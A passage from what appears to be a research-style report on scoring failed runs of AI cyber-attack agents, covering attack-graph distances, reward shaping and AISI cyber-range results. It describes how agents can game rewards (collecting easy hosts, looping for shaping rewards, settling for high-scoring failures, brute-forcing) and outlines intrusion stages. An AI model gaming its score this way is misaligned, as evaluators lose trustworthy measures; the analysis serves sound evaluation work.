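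CVSS scores can also change with time. Abraham and Nair compare two flaws, one with an exploitability score of 10.0 but no known attack code, and one with a score of 8.6 and widely available code. When they adjust for the availability of code, the first flaw drops to 8.5 and ranks below the second. An evaluator who uses such scores has to take them all from the same date, or two identical runs a few months apart will have different distances.

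Measured success rates would be a better source of distances for AI agents. If each hop's distance is based on the logarithm of Kimi K3's success rate in the RangeFactory tests, the first hop makes up 52% of the total, whereas chain progress counts it as a third. A run that stopped after two hops would score 0.76 instead of 0.67. These distances describe Kimi K3 with a good deal of information about the network, and another model would have different ones. To compare models, an evaluator would need to use the same distances for all of them. Otherwise, the same position on the same network would get a different score for each model.

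A distance that combines two units is hard to interpret. Core Security's software combines each attack's running time and past success rate into one number. Hoffmann suggests keeping time and success separate, or estimating the attacker's chance of reaching the goal within a fixed budget. For a failed run, the second option would give a result such as "a 40% chance of finishing in ten more hours", which is easier to use than a blended distance.

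### Privilege graphs and the average attacker

Measuring security by an attacker's remaining effort is older than the planning methods described above. Abraham and Nair trace one of the earliest mathematical models to 1994, when Dacier and colleagues represented a system as a privilege graph, in which points are sets of privileges and arrows are ways of getting from one set to another. The work of Dacier, Deswarte and later Ortalo led to a measure called mean effort to failure, the average effort an attacker would spend before reaching the target. Mean effort includes detours, whereas distance assumes that the attacker makes no wasted moves.

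The difference is large on the example network. Suppose the attacker picks uniformly at random from the gains open to it until it reaches the goal.

| Position | Least number of actions | Average number for a random attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 11.1 |
| X | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 6.5 |
| Z | 3 | 7.5 |

X is now the closest to the goal and Z the furthest away. X has already taken every workstation, so it has no dead ends left. An attacker choosing hosts at random from Y's position would take 4.5 workstations on average before reaching the goal. If an agent can't tell a dead end from a useful host, X's time on the workstations was not entirely wasted. But an agent that can read a network map would skip them, and the average would then be misleading. The ranking therefore depends on what the evaluator assumes about how the attacker chooses its next move.

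Averages also take more computing. Homer et al., in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks*, warn that the graph of all possible attack states can quickly become too large to build. The example network has 12 privileges but 452 possible sets of privileges that an attacker could hold, and one more workstation would raise the number of sets to 900.

### Objections to the shortest path

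Defenders have long used the length of the shortest attack path to compare networks, assuming that an attacker will choose the easiest way in. Idika and Bhargava, in *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, give several reasons why an attacker might not. The attacker may not know the shortest path, may expect defenders to watch it, or may have skills better suited to a longer one. For example, a Windows expert could reasonably take a longer path to avoid Linux machines. The same applies to an AI agent, so an agent that stops two actions from the goal by the shortest path may need far more than two actions to reach it.

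Idika and Bhargava's main objection is that the shortest path hides the number of alternatives. They compare a network that has seven one-step paths to the target with another that has one one-step path and several longer ones. Both have a shortest path of 1, but the first is clearly less secure. They say Ortalo and colleagues had already raised this problem.

Failed runs can tie in the same way. Suppose two runs are each one action from the goal, and each action that could reach it has a 30% chance of working. A run with one such action available has a 30% chance of finishing. If the other run has seven, and their outcomes are independent, its chance is 1 − 0.7^7, or about 92%. The real advantage would be smaller, because an agent that fails at one attack is more likely to fail at similar ones, but it would rarely be zero.

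Counting the paths instead ignores the effort each one takes. Idika and Bhargava describe a network with 20 attack paths, each of which takes 25 times as much effort as the only path in another network. The network with 20 paths may still be safer. The mean path length can also mislead. If a network has seven paths, all one step long, and defenders close six of them, the mean remains 1 and doesn't reflect the improvement. If a new flaw opens a long path, the mean rises and the network looks safer.

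They therefore recommend using several measures together. One network is clearly less secure than another if it has a shorter shortest path, more paths, and a lower mean path length divided by the number of paths. If the measures conflict, a security engineer has to decide which matters most. An evaluator could do much the same for failed runs by reporting both the distance and the number of different plans that achieve it. On the example network, X, Y and Z each have only one set of actions that finishes the attack, so the number of plans would add nothing to the distances.

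Idika and Bhargava define the length of a path as the number of vulnerabilities the attacker must exploit. They reject more refined measures because severity ratings only rank vulnerabilities. A flaw rated 8 is not twice as hard or as easy to exploit as one rated 4, so adding the ratings has no sound meaning. They also regard measuring an attacker's effort in time or resources as an open problem. A plain count is crude but easy to interpret. It would make sense to publish it beside any weighted distance so readers can see how much of the result comes from the weights.

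### Counting undiscovered flaws

Some goals lie behind software with no known weakness. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) measures a network's security in such cases by k, the number of different zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that nobody has yet disclosed) an attacker would need to reach a given target. A larger k means a safer network, because one attacker is unlikely to have many such flaws at once.

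Known attacks add nothing to this distance, and each new flaw adds 1, however often the attacker uses it. Suppose the jump host and the database server are the only machines on the example network with no known weakness, and they run different software. The start, X and Y are then two flaws from the goal, while Z is one flaw away because it has already got into the jump host. If the two machines ran the same vulnerable program, one flaw would open both. The start, X and Y would then be one flaw away, and Z would need only known attacks to reach the goal.

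The count gives X and Y no credit for anything they did, so it is too coarse to be the only score. It would be useful where discovering a new flaw is the main obstacle and the other steps are routine. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues note in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that computing the exact value of k is intractable and that the original method assumes a complete attack graph, which is hard to generate.

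### What evaluations of AI agents report instead

No published evaluation of an attacking AI agent appears to report the distance to the goal on an attack graph. The four benchmarks in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* that give partial credit all use milestones or separate scores for stages of the attack. Peng and colleagues describe AutoPenBench's progress rate as the depth an agent reaches on its way to the goal, but it is a share of milestones. It would equal a distance only if every milestone were required and equally difficult.

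*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) comes closer to describing how an agent moves through a network. It evaluates the second version of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing agent, partly on 13 practice machines with 9 to 22 subtasks each. Besides completed tasks and subtasks, it reports how varied the agent's lines of attack were, how often the agent backtracked, and how long it took to change direction. These last three measures can help explain why a run stalled, but they don't measure how far from the goal it ended, since an agent that backtracks often can still finish close to the goal.

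*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* grades progress by milestones, which is surprising because classical planning produced the distance estimates. The researchers compare each run with the known solution by hand and decide which of eleven milestones it reached. Some of these milestones, such as finding several possible weaknesses without knowing which will work, come before the agent has gained any access, so an attack graph of privileges would give no credit for them. Milestones may well be the better choice for single vulnerable programs, like the 120 in their test, because the distance in privileges would often be 1 until the attack succeeded, and in those cases every failed run would score zero.

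### Several goals

When a task has more than one goal, the evaluator has to specify whether the agent must reach all of them or just one. Suppose the task on the example network requires both workstation p1 and the database server. From the start, p1 is three actions away and the database server is six. Reaching both takes seven actions rather than nine, because both routes use the accounts on the web server and the file server. X and Z are each four actions from having both, so their progress is 0.43. Y is three actions away, so its progress is 0.57.

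If either target is enough, X has already succeeded, because it holds p1. Y is one action away and Z is two. X ranked last when the database server was the only target, but now ranks first with the same access. MHBench's Success metric follows this rule, counting a run as a success if it takes a single critical asset. The distance to the nearest asset would reach zero as soon as a run took its first one, so it could not distinguish a run that took one database from a run that took all 48.

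Requiring every goal to be reached distinguishes those runs but makes the calculation harder. Hoffmann points out that even in the simple model of hops between hosts, finding the most efficient way to reach many targets is a Steiner tree problem rather than a shortest-path problem. A Steiner tree problem asks for the set of connections with the lowest total weight that joins several points, and an exact solution is hard to compute when there are many points. A list of the distances to each goal is easier to compute, but adding those distances together would count any shared parts of the routes more than once.

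### Routes missing from the graph

A distance is only as accurate as the attack graph used to compute it. A route missing from the graph can make the computed distance too long but never too short. In the earlier network with a second copy of the password on the web server, for example, an evaluator who doesn't know about that copy could compute too long a distance.

| Position | True distance | Computed distance | True progress | Computed progress |
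|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Z's measured distance to the goal is one action too long, so Z ranks behind Y although they are level. The missing route also made the starting distance too long, so the progress scores of X and Y are too high. Progress scores can therefore be too high or too low, even though any errors in the distances make them too long. This is a good reason to publish the distances as well as the ratio.

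Such gaps are common in graphs that software builds from scans. In Sommestad and Sandström's test, MulVAL wrongly ruled out full control of most of the machines that the human attackers took, so its graph would have put the attackers infinitely far from those targets until they succeeded. A graph can also go out of date. Salayma (2023), in *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs*, notes that when devices join or leave a network, the connections between hosts change and new attack paths can appear. On a range where defenders move or isolate machines during a run, the evaluator would have to compute the distance using the graph as it stood when the run ended.

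An evaluator who adds a newly found route to the graph should rescore every earlier run on that network, including runs that never used the route. Otherwise, old and new scores would not be comparable, because they would measure distance on different graphs. On the network above, rescoring would move Z level with Y even if a different agent had found the second copy of the password.

On a range such as Zero Energy, which has no planted route, the graph may contain no route to the goal until a run first succeeds. Both distances in the progress formula are then infinite, and the score is undefined. Recording it as zero would be a mistake, because the evaluator doesn't know how much work remained. Until someone finds a route, the evaluator can report the access each run gained, or the number of new flaws that would have to exist for the run to continue.

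## What agents are rewarded for when these scores become targets

A score calculated after one run can change how agents behave in later runs. The evaluator may explain the scoring in the task description, as Liu and colleagues did when they told agents that user-level access to more hosts usually scores better than full control of one. Developers may build several versions of an agent and keep whichever scores best. They may also train an agent on the score by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. An agent selected or trained this way can end up pursuing a higher score without being told how it is scored.

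### What each score pays for

Suppose an agent on the example network knows the attack graph, never fails an action, and tries to hold as many hosts as possible. Full control of the web server and the database password add no new host, so the agent avoids both where possible. With eight actions it takes the web server, the file server and all six workstations, which is run X. The complete attack takes six actions and yields four hosts, so spending the other two actions on workstations would bring the total to only six. On any budget from six to ten actions, the agent holds more hosts if it leaves the database alone. The two plans tie at 11 actions, and reaching the goal gives the higher host count only at 12, when the agent can take everything on the network.

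A score that counts privileges rewards the agent as much for gaining a privilege on a workstation as for gaining one on the database server, because every gain takes one action and adds one point.

When the score is the number of hosts compromised, an agent gets full credit for repeating one attack on identical machines but none for time spent looking for a new way forward. Claude Opus 4.6 took 20 of 30 hosts by repeating one attack.

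An agent that tries to shorten the distance to the goal ignores the workstations and takes the six necessary gains. However, the distance score doesn't reward exploration. A scan that reveals the jump host leaves the held set unchanged, so the distance stays the same and the scan earns nothing, even though an agent without a map can't finish the attack until it has found that host. An agent following a route that is missing from the evaluator's graph may earn nothing until it reaches the goal, whereas one following the mapped route is rewarded at every step. Training on distance therefore favours routes the evaluator already knew. Scoring the reachable set, limited to what the agent has discovered, does reward exploration, but it also rewards the agent six times for finding six dead ends.

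None of these scores deducts points for noise or damage. An agent that guesses thousands of passwords ends with the same access as one that reads the right password in a file, and so does an agent that crashes a server along the way.

### Paying for the change in a state's value

Developers have reason to reward partial progress, because an untrained agent almost never reaches the goal and so learns very little from a reward for the goal alone. Adding smaller rewards along the way is known as reward shaping, but an agent can learn to collect them without reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with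 a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Similarly, an intrusion agent rewarded for every login could collect rewards by repeatedly logging out and back in.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives every state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward for the change in potential whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′:

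F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the added reward is the new value minus the old one, so losing a host subtracts as much reward as gaining it added. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form doesn't change the best policy (the best rule for choosing the agent's next action). They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the developer knows more about the problem.

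The potential can be any function of the state, such as a host count or the progress score. A poor choice may slow learning, but it won't change which policy is best. According to Klassen, learning would be easiest if each state's potential equalled the total reward the agent could still expect from there by acting as well as possible. Ng and colleagues tried two approximations of this on small grids. In one, the potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8 because a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. In the other, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. For an intrusion agent, the equivalents would be minus the distance to the goal and the number of steps completed on a list.

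The proof for a single run is a short piece of algebra. Let the run pass through states s0, s1, …, sN, and let Ri be the ordinary reward for the step that leaves si. Without shaping, the run's total is U = Σ γ^i Ri. With shaping, the total is

U′ = Σ γ^i [Ri + γΦ(si+1) − Φ(si)], summed from i = 0 to N − 1.

For a run of three steps with γ = 1, the added part is

[Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + [Φ(s3) − Φ(s2)] = Φ(s3) − Φ(s0).

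Each value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same happens for any length and any discount factor, which leaves

U′ = U + γ^N Φ(sN) − Φ(s0).

The last term is the same for every run from the same start, so it can't influence the agent's choices. If runs never end, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then the middle term shrinks to zero and shaping adds the same constant whatever the agent does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement of this result by explaining that individual steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

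### The value that a failed run keeps

Because intrusion runs end, the middle term depends on the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Stopping runs at a step limit creates the same problem, because the state at the cut-off becomes the final state.

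The example network shows what this could do to an intrusion agent. Suppose the potential is the progress score, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. The agent holds what run Y held, so its progress is 2/3. It can stop there or try for the jump host and the database. Suppose the attempt has a 30% chance of success, and failure alerts a defender who removes all of the agent's access.

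| Choice | Goal reward only | With shaping, final value kept | With shaping, final value set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Attempt the goal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If the run keeps its final value, a success is worth 2 (the reward of 1 plus a progress of 1) and a failure is worth nothing, so the attempt is worth 0.60 on average, compared with 0.67 for stopping. The agent should therefore stop, although stopping never reaches the goal. The same is true whenever its chance of success is below one in three.

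Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in the state where a run ends. The same state keeps its usual potential in runs that continue past it. Removing only the shaping reward for the last step would not be enough, because the agent may have collected the difference in earlier steps. In the example, an agent that stops at Y's position now loses 0.67 at the end, which cancels everything it earned by getting there.

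The remedy removes partial credit for failed runs. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only reaching the goal earns a reward and every final potential is zero, all runs that miss the goal receive the same total. X, Y and Z would tie at zero. Shaping can still guide the agent step by step during training, but its total can't rank failed runs. A final score that does rank them gives the agent a reason to prefer some failures to others, and sometimes to prefer a high-scoring failure to a risky attempt at the goal.

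Developers can weaken this incentive, but not remove it, by raising the score for reaching the goal. If that score is 10 instead of 1, the agent in the example attempts the goal whenever its chance of success is above about 6%. Scoring the best position the run held, instead of the last one, removes the incentive in this example because the agent keeps its 0.67 even if the attempt fails. When the score counts hosts, a limited action budget can restore the incentive, because a doubtful attempt at the database uses up actions the agent could have used on easy workstations.

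### Rewards in simulated networks

Researchers who train attacking agents have to write these incentives down as numbers. They mostly train on simulators, where a host is a record in a program instead of a running machine, because learning takes far more runs than a cyber range could handle. In the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), from 2019, the agent receives a set reward when it gains full control of a host marked as sensitive. Network Attack Simulator's *Creating Custom Scenarios* describes how users can also set a penalty for each kind of scan. In the example in Network Attack Simulator's *Understanding Scenarios*, the reward is 1,000 for each of two target hosts and the penalty for a scan is 1 or 2, so the penalties have little effect beyond ranking the runs that succeed.

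CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, focuses on spreading from host to host. A later extension, described in C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function*, scores an agent by adding weighted bonuses and subtracting weighted penalties. The agent earns bonuses for actions such as owning a machine, raising a privilege or collecting data. Many of the penalties stop it from collecting the same bonus again, for example by attacking a machine it already owns or seeking a privilege it already has. Each of these penalties fixes one case of the fault that sent the bicycle in circles, where an agent can keep earning reward without making progress.

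*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) trains agents on StochNASim, a version of NASim that builds a new network of five to eight hosts for every run. The agent sees only the result of its latest action and has to gain full control of two sensitive hosts. It gains 100 points for each sensitive host and 5 for each ordinary one. It loses 1 point for each scan, 3 for breaking into a host and 3 for raising a privilege on it. Taking an ordinary host therefore loses at least 1 point overall, so it is worthwhile only if it opens a route to other hosts or reveals them. This scoring discourages the collecting that a plain host count encourages, since an agent in X's position would lose points on every workstation.

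The same penalties do little to discourage brute force. Simon and colleagues compared five versions of one learning algorithm that differed in how they remembered earlier observations. Three of them finished the task in 15 to 20 steps on average, with total rewards between 140 and 180. The best kept a running record of its findings, scanned a host and then chose a matching attack. Another of the three skipped scanning and tried each attack in turn until one worked.

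The published point penalties may explain why training did not correct this. Each host runs one of two operating systems and one of two services, so one of four attacks will fit. By a rough calculation, an agent that scans for both facts and then uses the right attack loses 5 points. An agent that tries the four attacks in random order loses 7.5 on average, ignoring the one-in-ten chance that a matching attack fails. The 2.5-point difference is small compared with the 100 points for a sensitive host. On a real network, however, the agent that guesses would launch about three failed attacks for every two that worked, and any of them could raise an alarm.

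Simon and colleagues also found that an agent trained on four fixed networks scored 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones, because it could memorise which actions had worked. An agent trained on constantly changing networks scored 167 on both familiar and new ones. A developer who selected agents by their score on the fixed networks would have picked the agent that failed on new networks. Even with changing networks, most of the agents did best on networks with seven hosts, which the researchers attribute to the network generator putting the seventh host in a predictable place.

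Slow simulators limit how many different networks researchers can use in training. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) describe existing simulators as too slow for realistic networks at scale and present a version of NASim rebuilt to run on graphics processors.

*Projecting Latent RL Actions* (May 2026) trains agents on a different measure from the score it reports. In training, an agent is rewarded for outcomes such as obtaining credentials or moving to another host. It gets no reward for an outcome it has already achieved, and can get a negative reward for a failed action. The reported score is the share of machines compromised. An agent can therefore be rewarded for obtaining credentials that never raise its score, which is sensible if credentials help it compromise machines later.

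The two best methods each compromised about 67% of the machines on networks they had not trained on. That figure is from the best of five attempts on each network and excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Two methods that could also choose invalid actions stayed below 20%, which means that much of the difference between scores came from how the software presented the choices. These percentages don't measure whether an agent compromised the machines that mattered.

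*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to training on distance. Its simulator runs on attack graphs in which some steps require all of their preceding steps, as the database server on the example network does. The agent earns a reward for reading or altering the data on a host, based on how sensitive that host is. Each attempt at any other step subtracts 1, so slow steps lose more reward because they fail more often and take more attempts. The total therefore measures how much effort the agent wasted on the way to the goals, and intermediate access earns nothing.

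The network was a model of 37 machines on a real cyber range. Nyberg and colleagues made 30 variants of it, trained on 15 and tested on the other 15:

| Attacker | Average total reward on new variants |
|---|---|
| Trained agent | −301 |
| Breadth-first search | −717 |
| Random choice | −736 |
| Depth-first search | −797 |

Breadth-first search takes the nearest available steps first, while depth-first search follows one route as far as it goes. Neither can tell a useful step from a useless one, so beating them is a modest achievement, as Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge. It is more impressive that the trained agent did almost as well on new variants as on its training variants, where it averaged −288.

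All four attackers have negative totals. A run in this simulator ends only when the attacker has reached every goal, but if an agent could have quit at once, it would have scored zero and beaten all four. Language-model agents can usually stop when they like, so a reward that subtracts points for every step also has to penalize giving up heavily.

When Nyberg and colleagues set the trained attacker against simulated defenders, it reached more goals on average than the other attackers, although it had never trained against a defender. They suggest that it preferred attacks through software flaws, which were faster and involved fewer steps that a defender could observe. The reward for speed happened to favour stealth on this network, but it would favour attacks that are easier to detect on a network where those are faster.

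### The wording of the task

Language-model agents usually learn what counts as success from the task description. Suppose two equally capable agents can each take up to eight actions on the example network. The evaluator asks one to compromise as many hosts as possible and the other to take control of the database server. The first produces run X, and the second takes control of the server in six actions and stops.

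| Task given to the agent | Hosts held | Progress to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| As many hosts as possible | 8 | 0.33 |
| Control of the database server | 4 | 1 |

The first agent scores twice as high as the second by hosts, and the second scores three times as high as the first by progress, although each followed its instructions. AgentCyberRange uses the first kind of task and RangeFactory uses the second, so comparisons of models across the two benchmarks on either score would partly reflect the different instructions.

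C-CyberBattleSim treats the difference as a property of the attacker and defines three tasks, each with its own rewards. A control task ends when the agent has full control of every machine it can take over, a disruption task when it has stopped every machine it can, and a discovery task when it has found every reachable machine and copied out its data. An agent pursuing disruption could leave the whole network unusable while holding few privileges, so scoring it by the access it held would miss most of what it did.

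The wording of the task also determines when an agent should stop. An agent asked to take one database has no reason to take workstations afterwards, and on a real engagement the client may not want it to. Singer and colleagues saw a model stop after taking one critical asset, which could be a failure to explore or a reasonable judgment that the job was done. To compare breadth with depth, an evaluator can give the same agent both tasks on the same network and score each run by the task it received, though this doubles the number of runs.

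### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to leave the score out of the task and state only the goal, so that an agent can't adjust its behaviour to a rule about user accounts and full control. But hiding the score doesn't help if the agent is trained on it, because the agent learns from the rewards what raises the score, and it does little against selection, because developers can see which version scored best. Hiding the score can also be unfair, because an evaluator who counts hosts without asking for breadth will mark down an agent for going straight to the target.

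Penalizing alarms directly discourages noisy actions, provided that the range can detect them. The attacker in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) gains 1,000 points for taking the target and loses 1,000 if detection or another failure ends the run. It loses 100 for running out of time, 100 for each action that changes nothing and 1 for every other step.

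Whoever chooses these numbers also decides how cautious the agent will be, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose the agent has one action left and can either attack the target, with detection if it fails, or do something harmless and run out of time. Attacking is the better choice only if it has more than a 45% chance of success. Halving the penalty for detection would lower that threshold to about 27%. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) found that training results for defending agents were sensitive to the absolute and relative sizes of penalties, so it makes sense to try several values before trusting any result.

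Caps on similar hosts reduce the reward for repetition. If each further workstation on the example network earns half as much as the one before, an agent that maximises its host score will include the database in its plan when it has at least seven actions, rather than at least 12. With exactly six actions, it would still skip the goal, because the web server, file server, jump host and two workstations earn 4.5 points and the complete attack earns 4. A cap can also undervalue a useful action, since an agent that takes a tenth web server to get a password it needs will earn almost nothing for it. Subtracting points for effort, as StochNASim does, avoids having to classify hosts by similarity but requires a penalty for every action.

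Rewarding the goal alone avoids all of these adjustments, and the best evidence for it comes from a study of defending agents. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained these agents on simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker held an average of 6.3 machines at each step when agents lost a point for every compromised machine, but only 2.0 when agents gained a point only if no machine was compromised and lost one only if all were.

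This probably won't carry over to attackers. A defender starts with a clean network, so it collects its reward from the first step, while an untrained attacker may never reach its goal. Bates and colleagues say that goal rewards work partly because each run begins in or near the goal state. They also found that agents that lost a point only once every machine was compromised did worst, allowing 10.3, and that these agents incurred the penalty less and less often as they improved.

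Bates and colleagues also advise evaluators to judge agents by a measure separate from the training reward, and one of their comparisons shows why a single measure isn't enough. On a more realistic network of 13 hosts, agents trained to keep the network clean let the attacker compromise slightly fewer hosts than agents trained on the standard reward did (1.29 against 1.41). But the attacker achieved its final objective, disrupting the most important server, 0.28 times per run against these agents, compared with 0.03 times against the standard agents.

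The equivalent for attacking agents is to report hosts, distance to the goal and alarms side by side. An agent that collects workstations will then show many hosts and little progress, and one that guesses passwords until something works will show progress and many alarms. However, the best agent may differ from one measure to another. Developers who need a single number for training or selecting agents will have to combine the measures, and the weighted score will become the new target.

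## Whether partial scores predict complete intrusions

Evaluators who report how far failed runs got often hope to forecast complete intrusions. If each new model completes more of an attack than the last, the trend should give some warning before a model completes all of it, even while the pass rate is still zero. This assumes that the remaining work resembles the work already done. If one very hard action remains before the goal, scores may stay flat for several generations of models and then jump, without any earlier sign of when the jump will come.

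AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, is the best place to check whether partial scores predict complete intrusions, because AISI has run many models on it and publishes both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete runs.

### The Last Ones

The range has about 20 hosts on four subnets, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps. According to the news site The Decoder, the agent starts inside the network with no credentials and has to reach a protected database. TechInformed describes an attack that begins with reconnaissance and web applications and continues through stolen credentials and movement between hosts. Later, the agent has to reverse-engineer software and compromise the system that builds the company's programs, and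 finally steal the data. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

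The average of 22 steps is a poor description of both the complete and the failed runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, which leaves 124 for the seven failed runs, or about 17.7 each. (AISI rounds its average, so the failed runs' average could be anywhere from 17.0 to 18.4.) The overall average is therefore about four steps above the average for failed runs and ten below the 32 steps in each complete run.

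By the same arithmetic, Mythos Preview's failed runs got only 1.7 steps further than those of Opus 4.6, although its overall average was six steps higher. The other 4.3 steps come from its three complete runs, which already count toward the pass rate.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in later tests, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. By July 2026, TechInformed counted four publicly available closed models that had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, whose average of 17 steps NIST published that month, finished once in 10 attempts.

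| Model | Average steps | Complete runs | Average steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 17.7 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | about 22 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Its bottom row is based on the assumption that the average of 28.5 covers the same two models that finished six and seven runs. Kimi K3 finished a run and Opus 4.6 did not, even though Kimi K3's unfinished runs ended slightly earlier.

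Extrapolating from average scores in February 2026 would have correctly predicted complete runs within a year, but would have put them too late. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, averaged 11 steps, and AISI found that it gets about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which puts Opus 4.5 near 11 as well. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16. A straight line through the two Opus scores gives 19 steps for April and 24 for July, and reaches the 32 steps of a complete run around the end of the year. The best models actually averaged 22 in April and 28.5 in July.

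The line would have given no pass rate, however. Ten runs that average 22 steps could include anything from zero to six complete ones.

### Even progress or a few hard steps

The argument for partial scores starts with the fact that a failed attack adds nothing to the pass rate, whether the agent completed 11 steps or 16. An agent has to complete the early steps to complete the attack, and it will need many of the same skills later, such as keeping track of credentials or recovering from a failed command. A model that gets further is therefore probably better at the whole task, and partial scores show the improvement months before the first success.

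This argument is at its best when all steps are equally hard. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability q and the run ends at its first failure. Over 32 steps,

average steps = q + q² + … + q³²

chance of a complete run = q³²

If q is 95.3%, runs average 16 steps and 22% of them are completed. If q rises to 97.6%, runs average 22 steps and 46% are completed. Each average corresponds to exactly one completion rate, so an evaluator could work out either one from the other.

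| Model | Average steps | Complete runs expected if all steps are equally hard (of 10) | Complete runs observed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 8.0 | 6 and 7 |

Every model finished fewer runs than expected if every step were equally hard. Any one of these shortfalls could be bad luck, but since every model fell short, the later steps are probably harder, as TechInformed also notes. Pass rates estimated from the averages would have been too high.

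The case against partial scores is that nearly all of an intrusion's difficulty may lie in one step. Suppose 31 of 32 steps are trivial and the agent gets past the other, step 18, with probability r. The average number of steps completed is then 17 + 15r. A model that can never pass step 18 averages 17.00, and one that passes it once in a hundred runs averages 17.15, a difference too small for an evaluator to detect. The average rises above 17 only when runs get past step 18, and those runs always finish, so the partial score adds no information to the pass rate.

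Weighting the steps by difficulty would fix the score in principle. If each step's distance is the negative logarithm of its success probability, and the easy steps succeed 99% of the time while step 18 succeeds 1% of the time, the first 17 steps are 53% of the list but only about 3% of the total distance. But an evaluator can't measure a step's success rate until some run has passed it, and a warning would be useful before then.

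AISI's other range of the time, Cooling Tower, fits this second case fairly well. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, and AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the result was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that it could do the rest of the attack once it had got past the office network. A low partial score in April would have wrongly suggested that most of the work remained.

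GLM-5.2's early progress on The Last Ones did not predict where it would finish. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first third of the list, up to step 11. It stalled there, and Opus 4.6 finished five steps ahead. AISI adds that curves of steps completed against tokens used can't show whether a model stalled on a hard step or lost track of a long task.

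Still, The Last Ones seems to have several hard steps with easier stretches between them, rather than a single decisive step. If one step were decisive, failed runs of every model good enough to reach it would end at about the same point. Instead, GLM-5.2 stops around step 11, the failures of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview average 16 and 17.7 steps, and those of the July models average about 22. On such a range, a partial score shows which hard steps a model has passed, but not how likely it is to pass the next one.

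A run that ends because its token budget ran out can also look like one stopped by an obstacle. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models succeed more often when they have more tokens to use. Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens. A run that completed its latest step just before the budget ended might have continued, while one that gained nothing over the last 60 million tokens was probably stuck, yet both could have the same score. Publishing the point in the budget at which each run last made progress would help distinguish them.

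### Zero Energy

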